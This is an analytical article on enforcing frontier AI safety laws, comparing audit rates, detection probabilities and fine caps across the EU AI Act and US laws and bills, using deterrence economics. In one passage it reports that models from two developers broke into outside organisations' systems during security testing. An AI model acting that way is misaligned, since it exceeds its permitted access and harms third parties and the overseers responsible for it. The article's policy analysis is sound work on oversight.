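# Optimal auditing and penalties for enforcing AI safety rules under limited verification capacity

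## AI safety rules and the bodies that check them

AI safety rules are laws that require companies training the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, and report incidents to the authorities. These rules change little unless someone checks that companies comply, and checking is slow, skilled work. The regulator usually has far fewer engineers than the companies it oversees, so it has to choose which companies to examine, how closely to examine them, and how heavily to punish violations.

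Suppose a company is about to release a new model. The law requires it to run a safety evaluation first, say a test of whether the model could help someone break into the control systems of a power grid. The test takes a month. If the company skips it, the model comes out a month earlier and earns an extra $30 million. The regulator has ten companies like this to watch and enough staff to examine two of them a year. Nobody outside the company is likely to notice a missing test unless an examiner goes looking, and even then the examiner may accept an old test report as if it were a new one. (The figures are invented, but the predicament is a real regulator's.)

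A company in this position is a *frontier developer*, one that trains the most capable models and falls under the safety rules for them. The *audit rate* (a) is the probability that the regulator examines a given developer, model or record in a given period, here 20% a year. The *detection rate* (d) is the probability that an audit finds a violation when there is one. If auditors catch a skipped test half the time and violations come to light only through audits, the developer faces a *detection probability* (p) of 20% × 50%, or 10%.

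The *penalty* (F) is what the developer loses when the regulator catches it. It can be a fine, an order to withdraw the model, or the loss of a whole market. A penalty of $200 million with a 10% probability of detection gives an *expected penalty* of $20 million. The *gain from violation* (G) includes any compliance cost the developer saves, minus whatever it spends on hiding the breach. In this example the gain is $30 million, which is more than the expected penalty, so a developer that cares only about money skips the test.

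Other people bear the risk of releasing the untested model. If the release adds a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage, the *harm* (H) is the expected loss, $50 million. *Joint welfare* is the total gains of developers, users and the public, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. Skipping the test adds $30 million in gains and $50 million in harm, so it leaves society $20 million worse off. A fine doesn't change joint welfare, because the treasury receives what the developer pays. Auditors' time does reduce it, because they could have spent that time on other work. Examining every developer every month therefore isn't necessarily best, since a regulator could easily spend more than $20 million to prevent a $20 million loss.

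### What the laws require

The European Union has the largest fines. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to threaten public safety or the wider market. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these higher-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Systemic risks range from help with biological weapons to loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of all general-purpose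 models, with or without systemic risk, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the office has sole authority over general-purpose models, whereas national authorities share in enforcing other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

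The same maximum fine applies to a provider that withholds documents, supplies misleading ones or denies the Commission access to a model. This is sensible, because if obstruction carried a much smaller fine than the breach itself, a guilty developer would refuse the audit and pay the smaller fine.

The Commission decides each fine case by case, up to the maximum. It can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, must give the provider a hearing, and must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also request measures that may worry developers more than a fine. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among them.

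California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), describes the underlying bargain, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. However, SB 53 does not require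 audits.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to the Californian model. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments agreed with the governor cut those caps to $1 million and $3 million. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the Attorney General will bring the cases. The Act does not require audits either.

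| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Mandatory audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Evaluate models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, though the AI Office may evaluate a model |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No |
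| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

Illinois's SB 315, which Ziosi counts among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired, goes further by requiring outside audits. In the other three jurisdictions, officials decide whether a developer is examined at all. SB 315 assigns the audits to private auditors, whose selection and pay raise problems of their own.

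The European cap on fines is far higher than the American caps. For the company that gains $30 million by skipping a test, a single $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if the Attorney General caught every violation. The Californian and New York caps can therefore deter this company only if one skipped test counts as dozens of violations, or if publicity and lost customers account for most of the punishment. Under the European cap, a large developer could in principle face a fine many times its gain, but the deterrent effect depends on the probability that the Commission finds out.

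### Rules on process and rules on outcomes

That probability depends partly on how a legislature writes the rule. A process rule might require a restaurant to log its refrigerator's temperature every day, and an inspector can check it in five minutes by reading the log. An outcome rule, such as one against poisoning customers, is closer to what the public cares about but much harder to check before somebody falls ill.

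AI safety law has both process rules and outcome rules. Process rules include requirements to publish a framework and follow it, and to report incidents within 72 hours. An outcome rule would require the developer to keep some risk below a set level, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that its model enables a major cyberattack. An auditor can check compliance with the framework rule by looking at whether the framework exists, whether the developer promised a certain test in it, and whether the test records are dated before the release. Checking the outcome rule requires estimating the risk, and the methods for doing that are so immature that two competent auditors could disagree by a factor of ten. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens doesn't help much, because a developer running ten times the permitted risk, one in a hundred per year, would still get through 99 years out of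 100 without one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an audit catches 90% of breaches of a process rule and 30% of breaches of an outcome rule. At an audit rate of 20%, the detection probabilities are 18% and 6%. The regulator would need three times as many audits, or three times the penalty, to make the expected penalty for breaking the outcome rule equally high. It would also make more *false findings*, in which an audit declares a compliant developer in violation, because these are more common where the standard is a matter of judgement.

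Process rules alone do not ensure safety, because a developer can follow a process faithfully and still release a dangerous model, especially if it wrote the process itself. SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little and to promise it vaguely. An auditor can measure a company's conduct against a commitment to "forty hours of expert testing before release" much more easily than against a commitment to "appropriate testing". The law creates this incentive even though customers, investors and rivals' frameworks push the other way, as the Attorney General may too.

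The European duties fall somewhere between process and outcome rules. Running evaluations and reporting incidents are processes. Mitigating systemic risk and ensuring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity sound more like outcomes, but the Act attaches no number to either. A voluntary code of practice fills much of the gap. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and those that follow neither it nor a European harmonised standard have to show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. The code turns a vague outcome into a longer list of steps, which auditors can check more easily.

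In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces rules using definitions it has little power over. Developers still decide, in part, what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If she is right, better access to models will raise the detection rate less than one might hope, because an auditor with full access would still be comparing the model with a standard its developer chose.

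Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders that makes a different complaint. The letter's signatories, including several civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much computing power a developer used or how a model scored in an evaluation. These are factual claims, so this part of the problem looks easier to solve than Martino Lena's.

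### How much checking the regulators can do

A regulator's *verification capacity* is its staff, tools, time and access to models. It limits how many audits the regulator can do and how much it can find in each one. The EU is the best example because enforcement has begun there. Providers have had to meet the duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

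The AI Office has a series of escalating powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or even to source code. It can do this when the documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. It can then request corrective measures and, after that, impose fines.

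Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" evaluate models, but no provision requires it to evaluate all of them, a fixed share, or any at all. A developer therefore cannot tell from the Act how likely it is to be audited, and the Office can skip any evaluation that doesn't seem worth the effort. Economists say that a regulator has *commitment* if it can announce an audit policy and keep to it even when a particular audit no longer seems worth the effort. The Act does not set such a policy for the AI Office.

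Reports of the Office's size vary. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which draws on an answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave 40 people working on AI safety out of 140. The European Commission states on its website only that the Office employs more than 125 people in six units, including the AI Safety unit. Virkkunen's safety figure is better sourced than Stan's, but the difference is small enough that it hardly matters, and it may arise because one figure counts a unit and the other a type of work.

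Sixty independent experts on the Scientific Panel and a newly appointed lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, support this core staff. But the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that it recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the present number of safety staff.

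The Office started with formal requests for information, the tool that required the fewest resources. Accounts differ slightly on when it sent the first ones and to how many companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports a Commission statement of 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but the letters had gone out earlier. Commissioner Virkkunen had already confirmed them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, and said they were sent that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, gives the date as 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's account. Forkast's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Virkkunen had confirmed the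 letters by then.

According to Euractiv, the figure of more than 30 refers to the companies that received questions about copyright, largely because they had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal approaches. The safety questions went to a smaller group, which Virkkunen described only as including some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months. The safety questions covered how developers prevent the theft of their models (by people or by AI), how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office may well have formally questioned fewer than ten developers about their safety practices in this first round, but the exact number is unknown.

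A request for documents is a weak form of audit because the developer writes the answers. Sending one takes the Office little effort, but a team of about 40 has to read the answers while also following up on incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating the two companies by October, although lawyers disputed whether the Act reaches that far. The Act leaves room for this dispute because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and a model undergoing internal tests may fall under that exclusion. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents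 there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

The public record shows no fines under any of these rules so far. Forkast counted none in the first month of enforcement, and the open letter in November was still urging the Commission to use its remaining powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. New York cannot penalise anyone before January. California, a year into its law, is still working out basic matters such as which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks need to be, according to Ziosi. A developer deciding whether to skip that month of testing therefore knows the maximum fine in each place, but has to guess the fine it would actually receive and the odds of receiving one.

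## When a penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a rule

Economists have a simple formula for how large a fine and the chance of receiving it must be to deter rule-breaking. It goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*, which treated breaking the law as a bet in which the offender keeps the proceeds but risks a penalty. Becker assumed that people take the bet if it is worth more to them, on average, than obeying the law.

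To apply this to a frontier developer, let V be its profit if it complies. If it breaks the rule it earns V + G, but with probability p it also loses F, so its expected profit is V + G − pF. Complying pays at least as well when V ≥ V + G − pF, which simplifies to

pF ≥ G.

The *deterrence condition* is that the expected penalty, pF, must be at least as large as the gain from violation, G. The smallest penalty that deters is therefore G/p for a given detection probability p, and the smallest detection probability that deters is G/F for a given penalty F. The condition does not depend on the developer's ordinary profit V, so it is the same for rich and poor developers, as long as both can pay.

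Suppose a developer with a turnover of 20 billion gains 50 million by skipping a required test (treating euros and dollars as equal). If the law caps the fine at 1 million, as California's does for a single violation, the developer still comes out 49 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Under the European cap of 3% of turnover, the fine can reach 600 million, so a detection probability of 50/600, about 8.3%, is enough for the expected fine to match the gain. If each audit has a 50% chance of catching a skipped test, one audit every six years is enough.

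That calculation uses the maximum fine, but the Commission has to weigh the gravity of each breach, so the actual fine may be lower. If the developer expects a fine of 200 million, the detection probability has to be 25%, which means an audit every other year. The European cap also deters young companies much less. A start-up with a turnover of 400 million can be fined at most 15 million, and if its investors value being first to market, a month's lead could easily be worth more than that.

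The formula assumes that the developer knows p. In practice, the developer acts on its own estimate of p, and it has little to base one on because no European fines are on record. If the true figure is 10% but the developer guesses 4%, it expects to lose 24 million rather than 60 million and skips the test.

The formula also assumes that the developer cares only about money, and only about the average outcome. Becker's own version allowed for people who dread a large loss or enjoy a gamble. A cautious board might comply at a detection probability well below 8.3%. Reputation and the consciences of staff also encourage compliance. Competition discourages it, because a developer that fears falling permanently behind will value a month's lead at far more than a month's sales. The fine may also come after the manager who skipped the test has moved to another company.

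### Fines that grow by the day

Several bills in the US Congress would fine developers for each day of a violation. In September 2026, Democratic senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would set "enforceable safety and security standards" for the most advanced AI, according to Schatz's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. It would also create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation, per day.

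Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner intends to keep trying.

With a daily fine, the penalty depends on how long the violation lasts. Suppose the developer releases its model untested, then ends the violation by running the test a month late. The most it can owe for that violation is 30 × $250,000, or $7.5 million, so it keeps most of its $50 million gain even if detection is certain. If it never runs the test, the maximum fine after a year is about $91 million, and a 55% chance of detection deters it.

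Daily fines penalize a violation more the longer it stays hidden, which partly makes up for slow detection. They also give the developer a reason to stop, since each further day increases the total. Neither effect helps much when the developer receives the whole gain from the violation in the first month.

How violations are counted matters just as much. If a court treats ten missing tests as ten violations, the late developer owes up to $75 million instead of $7.5 million. California's cap also applies per violation. At a detection probability of 10%, the state would have to count 500 violations to deter a developer from breaking a rule for a gain of $50 million.

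Other federal proposals set widely varying fines. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 bill that would fine anyone who deploys an advanced model outside a federal testing programme at least $1 million a day. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarises an earlier bill of Warner's, which would impose a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. A House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set a flat fine of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The table applies each rule to one violation by the developer with a turnover of 20 billion.

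| Rule | Fine for one violation | After 30 days | After a year | Detection probability that deters a gain of 50 million, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover | 600 million | 600 million | 8.3% |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | 30 million | 365 million | 14% |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Up to $250,000 a day | 7.5 million | 91 million | 55% |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 a day | 3 million | 36.5 million | None, at the minimum fine |
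| California SB 53 and the House draft | Up to $1 million in California, $1 million in the draft | 1 million | 1 million | None |

Where a bill sets a minimum fine, the actual fine could be much higher than the table shows. Some of these violations would also be very easy to detect. Warner's earlier bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at least 21 days before release. If the model is on sale and the agency doesn't have the weights, it knows without an audit that the developer has broken the rule. The chance of detection, p, is then close to 100%, so the penalty only has to match the gain.

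### Penalties that match the harm

So far the penalty has depended on the developer's gain, but a regulator could instead base it on the harm to others. A *gain-based* penalty, F = G/p, removes the profit from violating. A *harm-based* penalty, F = H/p, makes the developer bear, on average, the harm it imposes on others. For the company in the previous section, with a gain of $30 million, a harm of $50 million and a detection probability of 10%, either a gain-based penalty of $300 million or a harm-based penalty of $500 million deters a violation.

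Harm-based and gain-based penalties lead to different choices when a rule fits a case badly. Suppose the same month-long test would reduce the expected harm from some unusually limited model by only $2 million. The harm-based penalty is then $20 million and the expected penalty $2 million, so the developer skips the test, and joint welfare is $28 million higher than if it had complied. A gain-based penalty would make it run the test anyway. Economists tend to like harm-based penalties for this reason, and because the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's gain. The developer compares that gain with the expected penalty itself.

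A harm-based penalty requires the regulator to estimate the harm, which for AI is usually harder than estimating the gain, because estimates of a model's risk vary far more than estimates of the value of a month's sales. A gain-based penalty, however, leaves no margin for error. If the regulator sets the penalty at an estimated gain of $45 million and the gain is really $50 million, the developer will break the rule. A sensible regulator would therefore set the penalty well above its best estimate of the gain.

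The gain-based and harm-based penalties differ greatly for catastrophic risks. Suppose skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so H is $10 billion. With a gain of $50 million and a detection probability of 10%, the gain-based penalty is $500 million, which is under the European cap for our developer. The harm-based penalty is $100 billion, which is five years of the developer's turnover and more than it could pay.

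### When the developer cannot pay

The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. In Shavell's model, people choose how much to spend on preventing an accident and must pay damages if one happens. Someone with assets of A who causes a harm larger than A loses only A, so they choose their precautions as if the harm were A and take too little care.

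Suppose the developer has assets of $50 billion and faces a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It expects to lose 1% of its assets, or $500 million, although the expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion. It would still run a test that costs $50 million. But it would refuse to delay the model for six months at a cost of $2 billion, even if the delay removed the risk entirely and its benefit to society was five times its cost.

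The problem grows with the size of the disaster. The developer could cover five-sixths of a $60 billion loss but only a twentieth of a $1 trillion loss. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the prospect of a larger one gives its owners no further reason to take care. The worst disasters might also leave no working court to sue in.

Making lawsuits easier does not remove this limit. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages. This could greatly help victims of moderate harms, where the developer can afford the damages and the difficulty is proving the case.

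A more promising response is to penalise the violation itself, before any harm occurs. Under the AI laws already in force, a developer owes the fine for a missing test whether or not anyone gets hurt. The regulator can then use the gain-based penalty, which in the example is $500 million instead of $100 billion. A developer with assets of A still cannot lose more than A, so the probability of detection, p, must be at least G/A, where G is the gain. For a gain of $50 million and assets of $50 billion, that is one in a thousand. This approach deters only what the rule forbids, so the fine gives no protection if the required test would have missed the danger.

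Mandatory insurance is meant to cover damages that the developer couldn't pay itself. Suppose the law requires the developer to hold $100 billion of cover against the 1% risk of disaster, for which a fair premium is $1 billion. If the insurer can see that the developer ran a test which halves the risk, the premium falls by $500 million, rewarding the developer before anything has gone wrong. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance can make developers less careful, because it protects assets they would otherwise fear losing. It is also unclear who would sell the cover. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

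The law can also hold managers personally liable. A company's bankruptcy doesn't shield an executive from prison or a ban from the industry, and these penalties threaten the person who makes the decision. Fines on individuals would add little, because executives own far less than their companies do. But a prison sentence requires a high standard of proof, which is hard to meet when dozens of people contributed to a release, and the threat of prison may make managers so cautious that they hold back safe models.

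Withdrawing a model from the market can cost a developer more than a fine would. If the model earns $4 billion a year, a six-month withdrawal costs the developer about $2 billion, and a detection probability of 2.5% is enough to deter a gain of $50 million. Withdrawal also stops the model from causing further harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to give the federal government this kind of power and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

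However, withdrawing a model, unlike fining its developer, also deprives users of whatever the model was worth to them. A regulator may be unwilling to do that to millions of users over a missing test, and a developer that expects this will take the threat less seriously. The threat is also weak if the developer was about to replace the model, and has no force if anyone has already been able to download the model's weights.

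### Permission after a limited trial

All these replies deal with a developer that can't pay. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that harm-based penalties can fall short even if every developer has unlimited funds, because developers may sincerely believe their models are safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1% and the developer puts it at one in a million. The developer then expects to pay $1 million in damages, rather than the $10 billion the regulator would expect, so a $50 million gain from breaking the rule easily outweighs the expected penalty.

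The model has two periods and one developer. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. Including more users makes the developer more likely to learn how harmful the AI is. In the second period, it uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to release the AI to everyone or withdraw it. The harm falls on the whole population and rises with the number of users. The developer bears at most one household's share of that harm, so without regulation it releases the AI to too many users too early.

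Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works like full liability. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, the tax leads the developer to make the right decisions. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay less and releases AI that the regulator would hold back.

If the regulator charges in advance, using its own estimate of the harm, the developer pays regardless of what it believes. This works for the final decision, where the regulator can tax away all the revenue from an AI it considers harmful, but it doesn't lead developers to choose the right size of trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it values the trial too highly and runs it on too many people. The regulator can't correct for this by charging optimists more, because it can't observe beliefs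 and developers would pretend to be pessimists to get the lower rate. A single tax rate has to suit the average developer, so it will be too low for some and too high for others.

The paper's solution is to limit the number of users directly. When the risk is low, the regulator allows full release at once. When the risk is high, the regulator caps the size of the trial, looks at the results, and then permits wide release or orders a withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so the same cap works for all of them, whatever their beliefs.

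An invented example shows how much the cap can matter. Suppose there are 100 million potential users and a trial on 1 million would reveal the harm for certain. A smaller trial reveals it with a probability equal to the square root of its share of that million, so 250,000 users give a 50% chance. The best trial size depends on the ratio of the information's value per potential user to the expected net harm of admitting one more user now. With a ratio of 0.01, the paper's formula gives a trial of 250,000 people. An optimistic developer whose ratio is 0.02, because it overrates the information and ignores most of the harm, would choose the full million, four times as many.

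The paper also models limited liability by assuming that a tax can never exceed the developer's revenue in the same period. Taxes on actual harm then fail even when everyone agrees about the risks. The cap on users still works because it doesn't depend on collecting a large sum after a disaster.

Penalties can still be useful. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could match the results of the cap if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users. Such a tax is effectively a penalty for breaking a rule, and its size depends on the developer's revenue rather than on the harm. It can deter even a developer that doesn't think its AI is dangerous, as long as the developer believes the regulator will notice the extra users and take the money.

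The model assumes that the regulator will notice a violation. That is reasonable for a public release, since a company would struggle to hide selling an AI model to 100 million people. It is less reasonable when a company uses the AI model internally. A limit on customers also would not have prevented the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, which happened during security testing.

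The case for trials also depends on whether they reveal the dangers that matter. A trial on 250,000 people will probably show whether a model gives bad medical advice, but it may well include nobody who wants to build a biological weapon. If it does include such a person, the trial itself could cause the disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a limited trial. The release shows that a developer will sometimes run one voluntarily, though in their theoretical model an unregulated developer's trial is larger than it should be.

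The paper judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs and assumes that developers are more optimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap delays useful models for no benefit. Where a release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no second stage, so the regulator has to allow or forbid the release based on what it knows beforehand.

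## Frequent small penalties compared with rare large ones

A 50% chance of being fined 100 and a 1% chance of being fined 5,000 both cost a developer 50 on average, so a developer that cares only about the average treats them as the same threat. The second is cheaper for the regulator, because catching half of all violations takes far more auditors than catching one in a hundred, while a fine of 5,000 costs hardly more to collect than a fine of 100.

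Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974) that rare large penalties cost less to enforce than frequent small ones. If the regulator halves the detection probability and doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same, and so do the number of violations and the harm they do. Only the cost of enforcement falls. The regulator can repeat this step until it hardly audits at all. The argument works best for fines, which only transfer money, whereas society has to pay for prison guards and buildings.

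In their review of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) analyze the case in which fines have an upper limit, which Becker did not formally work out. If an offender can pay at most w, the regulator can raise any fine below w and save money on detection while keeping the expected fine, pF, constant. The best fine is therefore w.

The table applies this to ten developers that would each gain 50 million from a violation. In this example, an audit costs 2 million and catches half of the violations it looks for (both figures are invented).

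| Fine | Detection probability that deters | Audits a year across ten developers | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 10 | 20 million |
| 600 million | 8.3% | 1.7 | 3.3 million |
| 5 billion | 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 million |

With a fine of 5 billion, the regulator would audit one developer every five years and could do without most of its staff. Few people think this is a sensible way to regulate, and economists have studied the reasons for decades.

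### Why the largest fine is rarely the best one

Some offenders can't pay a large fine, so deterring a start-up with assets of 400 million takes a detection probability of 12.5%, however large the fine. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991), also by Polinsky and Shavell, shows that when some offenders are richer than others, the best fine is generally less than the richest could pay. The regulator has to audit often enough to deter the poorer developers, and at that audit rate, taking everything from a rich developer would deter it even from conduct that does more good than harm. This objection to rare large penalties is weaker for AI than for most industries, because a regulator with ten developers to watch could audit the poorer ones more often.

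Risk aversion is a subtler problem, because people who dislike risk fear a rare, large fine more than a frequent, small one with the same average. Take an owner with wealth of 10,000 whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common way to model risk aversion. A 50% chance of losing 100 lowers this owner's expected satisfaction by 0.25 units, and a 1% chance of losing 5,000 lowers it by 0.29. The regulator could cut the 1% to about 0.86% and deter the owner as well as the small fine does. It would then collect 43 on average instead of 50, but the owner would be no better off. The difference of 7 is the owner's cost of bearing the risk, and nobody receives it. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders dislike risk enough, this loss exceeds the savings on audits.

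That loss arises only if somebody risks being fined. AI laws penalise developers for failing to meet a duty, so a developer can avoid the risk by complying, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the argument for the maximal fine then holds again. The argument is weaker if auditors make false findings, because compliant developers then also risk a ruinous fine.

Courts may also be less willing to uphold larger fines. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, points out that Becker's argument treats the penalty and the probability of conviction as separate choices. When courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. Suppose audits catch 10% of violations, and courts uphold 90% of fines of 500 million but only 40% of fines of 1 billion. Doubling the fine then lowers the expected penalty from 45 million to 40 million.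 Andreoni concludes that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. The effect is probably weaker under the AI laws, which rely mainly on fines outside the criminal courts, where the standard of proof is usually lower. Still, a judge asked to approve a fine of several hundred million euros will probably want better evidence than one outdated test report.

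A uniform maximum penalty also gives offenders no reason to choose the lesser offence. Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted in 1974), observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A developer might gain 40 million by cutting a safety test short and 60 million by skipping it. If either breach carries a fine of 600 million and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 30 million for each, so skipping the test is more profitable. If the regulator lowers the fine for a shortened test to 100 million, shortening the test earns the developer 35 million after the expected penalty, compared with 30 million for skipping it, so the developer runs at least part of the test. Some developers that would have run the full test may now shorten it, but Polinsky and Shavell find that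 a somewhat lower fine for the lesser offence is still worthwhile.

They also give a reason for smaller fines that applies particularly well to audits. A police officer can catch drivers who litter as well as drivers who speed, so one patrol sets the detection probability for both. An auditor who reads a developer's release records may find a skipped test or a late incident report. If skipped tests are so harmful that deterring them requires a detection probability of 8.3% even with the maximum fine, the same audits will detect late reports with that probability too. A late report that does 1 million of harm then needs a fine of only 12 million. Raising that fine to 600 million wouldn't let the regulator cancel any audits, because it would still need them for the skipped tests.

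None of this justifies fines as low as the American ones. Polinsky and Shavell think many real fines are too low to deter adequately. They cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on companies averaged 33% of the harm done, though the estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Becker's advice to raise fines before hiring more auditors is good where fines are small, but following it until fines reach the maximum is a mistake.

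### Whether certainty deters companies more than severity

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 10% rise in the detection probability and a 10% rise in the fine. A risk-averse offender responds more to the fine, and a risk-seeking offender responds more to the probability. Many judges believed that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and Becker inferred from this that offenders must be risk-seeking. Limited assets can produce the same pattern, because raising a fine beyond what an offender can pay adds little deterrence.

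In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) studied how the likelihood and size of sanctions affected pollution from American chemical plants that discharge wastewater under the Clean Water Act. When sanctions were both likely and large, raising either the likelihood or the size reduced pollution, and likelihood had the greater effect. When sanctions were rare and small, raising either one increased pollution.

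Earnhart and Friesen's 2014 working paper describes an earlier version of the study in detail. It covers 406 plants and 23,193 monthly observations from 1996 to 2001, and compares each plant with itself over time. The outcome is the amount of suspended solids a plant discharged, divided by the amount its permit allowed. Earnhart and Friesen measured certainty by how often federal authorities imposed sanctions, and severity by how large those sanctions were. They estimated the effect of a plant's own past sanctions separately from the effect of sanctions on other plants.

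The working paper gives much weaker support for certainty than the headline suggests. More frequent sanctions on other plants were associated with more pollution in 70% of the observations and with less in only 10%. Larger sanctions on other plants were associated with less pollution in 31% and never with significantly more. When a plant had itself received larger sanctions in the past, these were associated with more pollution in nearly all observations. Certainty outperformed severity only where enforcement was strong, and most plants did not face strong enforcement. Earnhart and Friesen found no significant effect of either certainty or severity under two of their three measures of enforcement.

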